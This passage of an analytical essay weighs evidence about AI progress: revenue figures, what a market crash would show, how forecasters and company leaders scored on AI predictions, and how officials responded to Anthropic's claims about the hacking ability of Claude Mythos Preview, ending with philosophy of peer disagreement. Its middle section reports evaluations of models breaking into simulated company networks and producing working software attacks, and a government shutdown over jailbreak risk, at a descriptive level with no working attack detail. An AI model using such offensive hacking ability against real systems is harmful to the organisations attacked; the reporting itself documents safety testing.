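Revenue could still be misleading if companies sold AI far below cost. But Anthropic's operating loss was only about three cents per dollar of revenue, so its customers' payments nearly covered its operating costs. Another danger is circular financing, in which an investor funds an AI company that spends the money on the investor's products. Wang and Chen warn that this may inflate private valuations. Sales to a bank or law firm that pays from its own income are better evidence than sales to a start-up spending investors' money.

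Revenue growth shows that some organisations can change quickly, which counts against any version of the argument that says all of them are slow. The growth fits a narrower version, in which AI spreads first where people can easily check its work. It is weaker evidence about what AI will do by 2030, because customers are paying for today's models.

### What would a crash show?

AI shares have already fallen for reasons unrelated to what the models can do. *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) attributes the company's November fall to a board investigation into chief executive Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and high inflation. On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell another 7.8% after a report that it would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Xinhua also links that day's fall in AI shares to OpenAI's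 disappointing revenue, which is more relevant to the models but could have many causes.

How much an onlooker can learn about AI from a crash depends on what sets it off.

| What sets off the crash | What it suggests about the models |
|---|---|
| Higher interest rates or an accounting scandal | Almost nothing |
| A rival releases an equally good model that costs much less to run | AI has improved |
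| Loans fall due before enough revenue arrives | AI is earning money more slowly than lenders expected, perhaps because firms are slow to adopt it |
| Many customers cancel because of repeated errors | Models are less reliable than their makers said |
| Outside testers can't reproduce the published results | The original capability claim may be false |

In the last two cases, the cancellations and the failed tests are the evidence, and they would be just as informative if share prices had risen.

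A crash could also affect what AI can do in future, because companies that pay for research with investors' money would have less to spend. A forecast that AI will reach some level by 2030 could then become less likely to come true, even if it was reasonable when it was made. Companies that survived might be able to rent unused data centres cheaply, which would partly make up for the lost funding.

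A crash in AI share prices would not change the models people were already using. Anyone who suspected the models had never worked could give them the same tasks again, or check a benchmark such as the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects.

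## Who has been more accurate about AI progress, believers or sceptics?

Many forecasts about 2025 and 2026 can now be checked, so we can compare believers, who expected AI to improve quickly, with sceptics, who expected slow progress or a stall. The comparison needs some care, because sceptics can copy one another just as investors and governments can.

### How disbelief spreads

Banks in the cascade model copy refusals as readily as purchases, and fear for one's reputation can likewise encourage scepticism as well as belief. A researcher who is alone in predicting a breakthrough next year risks looking foolish, while one who joins colleagues in predicting slow progress will share any mistake with them.

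Sceptics share sources as well. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Sceptics who quoted the survey in 2025 added no new evidence by repeating it.

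Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such a result, in July 2025, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Marcus may have reached that view independently. But people who take a strong public position for or against AI have something to lose by changing their minds, so their later statements are weaker evidence.

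Believers and sceptics may also mix too little to correct each other. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI found many "AGI-pilled" people at a conference in Berkeley, but fewer who thought AI was practically useless. People who mostly meet their own side can easily overestimate how many others have reached the same view independently.

Public reports about AI can mislead because some experiences are more likely to be reported than others. Suppose 100 engineers try a coding model, and it helps 70 of them. If 20 of the disappointed engineers write about it online, but only five of the satisfied ones do, readers will see four complaints for every favourable report. When banks announce the AI products they buy but not the ones they reject, the bias runs the other way and makes AI look better. Readers need to consider who would have spoken up in each case.

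None of this proves that sceptics copied one another, since people can make the same mistake independently if they all extend the same slow trend. Todd explains his own errors in a similar way. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure this would last, so he often guessed about halfway between the old rate and the new one.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd's scoring was informal. He compared the numbers in an article he had published in March 2025, and forecasts that he and others had made for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with what had happened by October 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this panel, which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events).

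He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts had underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
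| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel. He thinks part of the error came from misjudging how test scores grow. A score that doubles every few months can go from 5% to 80% in four steps, while someone who expects it to gain five points at each step will predict 25%.

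Todd is a believer who argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he also includes his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. Like most forecasters, including sceptics, he correctly expected that AI would not have had large effects on economic output or employment by now.

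### Two other scorings

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a forecasting tournament in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Four of the 38 concerned AI, and both the superforecasters and the experts had thought the actual results unlikely.

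| Result that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were clearly more accurate on these four questions, but their optimism helped less elsewhere. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

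Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from a much more bullish group of 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Its forecasts were too low for Cybench, a set of hacking problems (62% against an actual 82%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of small repairs to real software (88% against an actual 80.9%).

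Even this group expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The group also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Among these forecasters, people who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. Their forecasts were also not independent of one another. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, people became generally more bullish after OpenAI announced strong results for its o3 model partway through the survey.

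More recent forecasts from LEAP were again too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that level within weeks. But 33% meant five of 15 problems, as a reader pointed out, and earlier models had together already solved three.

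### Company leaders who were too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives believers a much worse record. By September 2026, this small website had graded five prominent predictions and judged only one correct, the Olympiad gold medal. Three of the four failed predictions came from heads of AI companies.

- **Elon Musk of xAI** said in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. At that point the best models still failed about a fifth of the small software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, which a good programmer can do.
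- **Sam Altman of OpenAI** wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Programmers did start using agents, but people were using AI for only 5.7% of work tasks by the end of the year.
- **Dario Amodei of Anthropic** said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October Amodei said this had come true inside Anthropic, but it was not true of programming in general.

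The fourth failed prediction came from Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

Companies can also be too optimistic about their own sales. In October 2026, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). OpenAI made this error in the same year that superforecasters set their revenue forecasts too low.

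*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, gives a more detailed test because it made many numerical predictions about a rapid takeoff. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised this to about 75%, which means a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. Although the scenario predicted faster progress overall than occurred, it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

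### Choosing which predictions to score

Todd and the Ledger reached such different results partly because they scored different predictions. The Ledger collects the "loudest" ones, and the boldest dates get the most attention. Even if a hundred executives were right on average about when AI would reach some milestone, the five who named the earliest dates would mostly be wrong.

Long-range forecasts put sceptics at a disadvantage. The researchers' median of 2054 for a famous maths problem could be proved too late in 2026, but it couldn't be proved correct until 2054. Any early list of settled long-range forecasts will therefore include some of the sceptics' failures and none of their successes. In the fairest comparisons, both groups answer the same question, with the same date, in advance, as they did in the 2022 tournament.

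The result also depends on how much a delay matters. Todd says people would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure. That standard would suit a firm that had dismissed its programmers because of Amodei's prediction. But a forecast that is a year too early would serve a government planning for 2035 better than one that is 28 years too late.

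### No single expert opinion

People can agree about what AI can do now and still disagree widely about what it will be able to do later. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees what AI could already do and what it would be able to do by 2030 (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). The two groups gave similar answers about the present, but 91% of the employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

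The public figure rose from 39% to 44% when the pollsters repeated the survey in late September, according to Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The figures exclude "don't know" answers, which made up 12% to 21% of the public's responses depending on the question. Including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%.

The employees and the public had similar views of how AI affects jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues think the gap between the two groups comes from their different experience with AI. Anthropic's employees use frontier models every day, but people who already expect a lot from AI are probably also more likely to take a job there.

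Outside experts are much more cautious than Anthropic's staff. In April and May 2026, LEAP members forecast when an AI system on sale could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. The median expert's views imply only a 40% chance by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039.

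The question actually asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. A member who expects the system in 2040 but thinks colleagues will be slow to admit it exists should give a later date. As in Keynes's newspaper contest, members have to predict one another's opinions. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that an earlier LEAP question had a similar problem. That question asked what percentage of the panel would say that progress by 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid, so an answer of 30% for "rapid" was not a 30% probability of rapid progress. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its wording.

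At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. They brought their dates forward in November, largely because the testing group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Their milestone is narrower than the panel's, so both dates could be right, but anyone who accepts both has to explain why AI that could outdo the best AI researchers in 2027 would need about another 20 years to master accountancy and law.

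### How far to trust a good record

People who expected fast progress have been more accurate about next year's test scores, but that record is much less useful for judging forecasts about 2050. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises the same issue for AI forecasters. They now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but researchers still need to learn how well that success carries over to other kinds of questions.

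The record also contains less evidence than the number of results suggests, because one fast trend explains many of them. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of about 65, calculated by dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result and multiplying the four ratios. But the forecasters' errors were probably correlated, since anyone who had underestimated AI in general would have been wrong on all four. If the four results count as a single surprise, the ratio is between 2 and 4.

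Extending the current trend has been a good way to forecast AI, but it works only while the trend lasts. At the start of 1997, people who expected internet traffic to keep doubling about every 100 days would have had the best forecasting record, just as its growth was slowing. AI shows no such slowdown so far, and METR's estimate suggests that progress has sped up.

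## What happened when officials acted on the Claude Mythos claims?

Anyone with access to a model can test a claim about what it does now, which nobody can do with a forecast about 2050. In April 2026, however, very few people had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking to release. Officials in several countries had to decide how to respond, and the first acted before any outside tester had published a result.

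### The announcement

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Anthropic wrote that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. The company said its new model showed "a leap in these cyber skills" and had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, would use the model to fix their software before hackers had anything similar. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and promised up to $100 million in free use.

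At that point only Anthropic and its partners had first-hand evidence. Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for powerful models, but it gave outsiders something to check. It described a few flaws that had since been fixed, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many others it published a hash, a string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that the two match. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin took the hashes as a sign of confidence, because Anthropic would lose credibility if it couldn't produce the flaws.

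The restricted release was weaker evidence that the model was dangerous. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI suggested to its investors that Anthropic might have limited access because it was short of computing power. Anthropic disputed this, and OpenAI is a competitor. But a company short of computing power would limit access to a new model whether or not the model was dangerous.

### Washington acts first

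On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and other large banks in Washington, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They wanted the banks to know about the risk and defend their systems. Three days later Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out".

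Officials acted while they were still working out what the model could do. Some of what they knew came from Anthropic, which had briefed senior US officials before the announcement, according to RTÉ. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the two were fighting over it in court, so the administration had little reason to advertise the company's products. The officials were therefore probably sincere, but they could still have been repeating what Anthropic told them.

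The meeting was also easy to arrange, since many of the bank chiefs were already in town. Suppose officials were 95% likely to call the meeting if the claim was true, and 80% likely if Anthropic had exaggerated. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, and an onlooker who had given the claim a 50% chance should raise it only to 54%.

Other authorities followed within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April. The Bank of England planned its own talks, and by then Wall Street banks had started testing the model, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). The results of those tests would have been valuable evidence, but banks have good reason not to publish their own weaknesses.

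The reaction in Germany was calmer. Banks there were discussing the risks with the central bank and the financial regulator by 16 April, according to The Star's *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026). Christian Sewing, head of the German banking association, said the model was no cause for panic but belonged in banks' daily risk management (Bloomberg's *German Banks Aren’t Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says*, 2026). Joachim Nagel, president of the central bank, said only that Mythos "appears capable" of quickly finding and exploiting flaws in financial institutions' software, according to Reuters' *Europe must prevent misuse of Anthropic’s Mythos, Bundesbank chief warns* (2026). Sewing's calm isn't much evidence against the claim, because he also thought German banks were well prepared and so could have stayed calm even if he believed everything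 Anthropic wrote.

### The first outside test

Britain's own AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that involved breaking into a test system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

The institute had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site.

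The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Large banks presumably have well-defended systems, so the test didn't show whether the model could attack them, which was the US Treasury's main concern.

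The simulation result was still much better evidence than the meeting in Washington. Suppose a model with the claimed skills had a 60% chance of being the first to finish the simulation, and a model only slightly better than its predecessors had a 15% chance. The likelihood ratio is 4, which would raise the onlooker's confidence in the claimed skills from 54% to 83%.

On 15 April, two British ministers told business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". The ministers had waited for a test and were accurate, but they did not mention that the test had no defenders. Their letter added no information about the model beyond what was in the institute's report.

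The same evidence then reached other regulators. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Natalie Black wrote to operators of essential services on behalf of Ofcom, the communications regulator, and linked to both the institute's report and the ministers' letter. On 15 May the FCA, which regulates British financial firms, joined the Bank of England and the Treasury in warning that the latest models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They didn't name Mythos or mention undefended networks. Anthropic had also agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators around the world, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). If twenty regulators issue warnings after the same briefing, those warnings amount to little more than one independent source.

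### The sceptics' case

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus guessed that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". Marcus hadn't been able to try it and relied on the AI and security expert Heidy Khlaaf and on a friend in cybersecurity who had not yet read all of Anthropic's reports. The opinion was therefore second-hand, like that of many officials who took the claims more seriously. Marcus also argued that government oversight is needed because outsiders can't tell a company's real concern from fear used as marketing, an argument that doesn't depend on access to the model.

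Security expert Bruce Schneier and others warned that early claims might overstate the immediate threat, according to The Record. The sceptics' argument grew stronger when the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (Digital Watch) reported that it scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Schneier noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. If a similar model was on sale and no disaster had followed, Anthropic's caution looked excessive.

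Wiblin answered that the lack of visible disasters was weak evidence, because safeguards might be working or most break-ins might still be undiscovered. If GPT-5.5 really was as good as Mythos, dangerous skills were spreading faster than people had thought. The comparison therefore counted against the claim that Mythos was far ahead of other models. But it supported the claim that AI had become very good at hacking, which is the only one of the two that a bank needs to consider when deciding whether to improve its defences.

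Some of the comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic's partners received. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version.

| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in later results | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

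Ten attempts are too few to compare models precisely. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the newer version's three successes on Cooling Tower, which no other model had completed, are harder to attribute to luck.

### One claim becomes two

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, reviewed the public evidence and examined the two skills separately.

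The evidence for Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of this skill, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The difference did not show on several older tests because both models scored close to the maximum. Wiblin cites a more direct comparison, in which Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks on a version of the Firefox browser and Opus 4.6 produced two.

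The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But people were also searching much harder, because of Anthropic's $100 million in credits. The totals alone can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more spending. May's total, 3.62 times the average, could come from a model that finds 3.62 times as many flaws for the same money, from 3.62 times as much spending on an equally good model, or from flaws found per dollar and spending each rising by a factor of 1.9.

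Data on Firefox's security fixes partly separate the effect of the new model from that of the new search software. Firefox's developers made about 25 fixes a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when they were using Opus 4.6 with new software to direct the search for flaws. In April, with Mythos Preview, they made 423. Wiblin concludes that the software and the model both made a large difference. The developers may also have put in more effort in April, so the whole increase can't be credited to the model.

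By contrast, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, expected a long list of flaws and received five (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). They confirmed one, of low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, while Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, counts three and calls the fourth "just a bug". He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than earlier tools had.

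But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before. Even an excellent tool will find little in code that other good tools have already searched. The result suggests that earlier AI models were good at finding flaws, but it doesn't show what Mythos Preview would have found if it had scanned the code first. In November an automated Anthropic scanner sent curl 45 more claimed flaws, 44 of low severity and one of medium, according to Stenberg. If many of those turn out to be real, the earlier searches missed a lot.

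Reports from Anthropic's partners were also mixed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers but that the model had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported doing a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but credited several leading models, including OpenAI's. The partners had reasons to praise Mythos Preview, since they used it for free and perhaps wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic, so these qualifications make their praise easier to believe.

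Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Both save people time, so they could matter a great deal in practice, but they are a smaller achievement than the leap Anthropic had described.

### The June shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, a modest improvement on the preview, and Fable 5, a version for general use. Three days later it disabled access to both because of a US export control directive, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). The government cited a risk of jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic called the risk minimal (Crosman, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*, 2026).

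*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the crackdown to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon's cloud business had tested Mythos Preview as an Anthropic partner, so it had more first-hand experience than most. It also sells access to Anthropic's models, which would give it a reason to keep quiet about problems. If Jassy was reporting a weakness that Amazon's own staff had found, the call was good evidence that the safeguards could fail.

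The directive added little evidence about what the models could do. Officials were worried about the safeguards and assumed the hacking skills were real. A shutdown costs far more than a meeting, but Anthropic and its customers paid most of that cost, so the shutdown is weaker evidence of officials' confidence than spending the same sum from their own budget would be.

On 26 June the government let some US companies use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The White House cleared Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a cyber review, and access returned at the start of July (Ticong, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, 2026). Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, so the return of access doesn't show that the original fears were baseless. Fable 5 now passed requests that triggered its security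 controls to an older model (Crosman, *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*, 2026).

### Were officials right to act?

Officials could be right to call in the banks even if they thought Anthropic was probably exaggerating, because a small chance that the claims were true can justify precautions that cost little compared with the possible losses. The British ministers asked for very little. They wanted boards to discuss the risk, and firms to get a basic security certificate and sign up for free warnings of attacks. These steps would have been sensible even if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

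For the same reason, onlookers shouldn't have taken official alarm as confirmation. Wiblin noted that governments, banks and software firms with inside information were acting as if Anthropic was right, but that they might have been bound by confidentiality agreements or anxious to please the company. Their actions were reasonable evidence in the case of firms that had run the model on their own code and could have found it disappointing, but much weaker evidence in the case of officials who would have acted on even a small chance that the claims were true. Wiblin also withdrew an earlier description of Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", which went further than the evidence Anthropic had published.

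How long officials should wait for better evidence depends on what they plan to do. Britain's ministers had results from their own testers eight days after the announcement. The US Treasury would have gained little by waiting that long to hold a meeting, since a false alarm would have taken up only some of the banks' time and attention. Shutting down a model that customers already rely on is much more disruptive, so a week of testing first is usually worth the delay, unless attackers are likely to use the weakness within that week.

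## How can someone who cannot test the models weigh the evidence?

Most people will never test a model on a simulated company network, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview. They depend on claims from people who have tested the models and from many more who haven't, and those people disagree. An onlooker could defer to people who are better placed to judge, adopting their opinion or some average of their opinions. Philosophers disagree about how far a reasonable person should defer.

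### When equals disagree

The simplest case is a disagreement between epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this for years, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Christensen thinks both should consider the two answers about equally likely.

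*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) states this equal weight view more exactly. When you and a friend disagree about a question, you should be as confident that you're right as you would have been if someone had told you about the disagreement before you thought about the question. That earlier estimate should take the circumstances into account. If you knew that your friend couldn't think straight in hot weather, and the day was hot, you might have put your chance of being right at 80%. And if you work out that each share of a modest bill is $28 and your friend gets $280, you can trust your own answer, because you would have expected an absurd-looking answer to be wrong.

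Elga's main argument is that otherwise people could conclude they were the better judge without ever learning who was right. In his example, two friends watch a long series of horse races, often disagree about which horse won, and never hear the official results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure of being right each time, then after 100 disagreements that friend would conclude that they had been right in about 70 of them and were the better judge.

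Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, replies that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence justifies only 30% confidence in a claim, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They then split the difference at 80%. On the equal weight view, 80% is now the reasonable confidence for them to have, even though both misread the evidence.

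Under Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, a person weighs both the original evidence and the fact that others read it differently. If a mathematician finds a valid proof but several colleagues independently declare it unsound, the mathematician should become less confident, because anyone can make a mistake without noticing. But a valid proof is very strong evidence, and it doesn't lose all its force because one colleague failed to follow it.

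Two analysts might read the AI Security Institute's report on Mythos Preview and disagree. One concludes that large banks are in danger, and the other points out that the simulated networks had no defenders. Under the equal weight view, each should move halfway toward the other's opinion. Under Kelly's view, the analyst who read the report correctly should move less. The difference between these views doesn't matter for someone who has read none of the test reports, because Kelly agrees that a person whose only evidence is peers' opinions should weigh them equally.

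Elga and Kelly also agree about large numbers of peers. Elga says that if 99 peers have independently reached a different answer, theirs should far outweigh yours. Kelly accepts that the opinions of enough independent peers can outweigh the original evidence, but adds that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Goldman made the same point about the guru's disciples.

The equal weight view also has a problem when applied to itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes the view, so anyone who does must become less sure of it on learning this. According to *More hope for conciliationism*, views of this kind have since had a largely negative reception.

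In practice the view requires less deference than it seems to. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about all these related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion and needn't give Beth's opinion equal weight. Believers and sceptics about AI are often in the same position. They disagree about whether tests mean anything and whether companies exaggerate, so each side can discount the other without breaking Elga's rule. Elga accepts that people will mostly defer to those who already share their views. This eases the worry that his rule would make people suspend judgement on everything, but it does little to help an onlooker work out which side is right.

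### How modest should an outsider be?

The same argument also went on outside academic philosophy. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) takes a stronger position than most philosophers do, arguing that your own conviction should count for no more than one other peer's and that the experts' view should settle most questions.

Lewis imagines Adam, who is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is 40% sure. They are peers and have heard all of each other's reasons. An outsider who knew nothing about trees would average their estimates and say 60%. Over thousands of such trees, averaging would produce smaller errors than siding with either of them. Adam and Beatrice should therefore say 60% too. If Adam went higher because the leaves still looked like oak leaves, he would be counting the leaves twice, since they were already the reason for his 80%.

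People often justify not deferring to experts by finding a fault in them. An onlooker might say that employees of AI companies must be biased because they own shares. Lewis answers by asking, "How are you better?" The employees may be biased and still know far more than the onlooker, who may have different biases. Someone who thinks they have evidence the experts lack should show it to them. If it barely changes the experts' minds, it was probably weaker than it seemed.

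Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, took the other side in *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. Its first chapter, *Inadequacy and modesty*, is about when people should think they may be able to do something unusually well. He argues that this depends on how the institution they disagree with works. Share prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it. A central bank can keep a bad policy for years because its officials gain nothing personally from getting it right.

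Yudkowsky also argues that a good reasoner uses all the available evidence, including evidence about how carefully they have reasoned. Modesty discards that evidence by putting a careful person and a crank in the same class, people who think they know better. He adds that nobody defers to everyone. Most people believe in God, so modest atheists have already used their own judgement to decide whose opinion counts. Lewis, who puts the probability that God exists at about 10%, replies that most believers did not reach their belief independently.

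Each position can lead to serious mistakes. Yudkowsky concedes in *Living in an inadequate world* that if you reason sloppily, you will find institutional failure "every time you go looking for it", whether or not it exists. Lewis has seen people with a reputation for correctly disagreeing with the consensus, and thinks they do better than chance but are still wrong more often than right.

Lewis's method is hardest to apply when it isn't clear who the experts are. In the early 1940s, for example, experts on explosives would generally have said that a bomb vastly more powerful than any existing one was impossible, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. Whether AI will do most office work by 2030 is a similar question, since AI researchers, labour economists and managers who have tried to automate an office all know different parts of the answer. Track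 records help only a little, because they mostly concern short-range questions. Lewis admits that working out which experts are relevant, and how independent they are, soon begins to look like studying the question itself.

Deference therefore makes most sense for claims about what AI can do now, and much less for long-range forecasts, which nobody can test yet. Yudkowsky's question about incentives is useful for both. A short seller who discovered that a model didn't work could make money by saying so, unlike an engineer at a bank that had just announced it was buying the model.

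### Keeping two numbers

Lewis recognises that modest people can mislead one another through the double-counting Eyster and Rabin described. If Beatrice hears Adam's estimate of 80%, raises her own from 40% to 60% and tells Charlie only the 60%, Charlie will count part of Adam's opinion twice.

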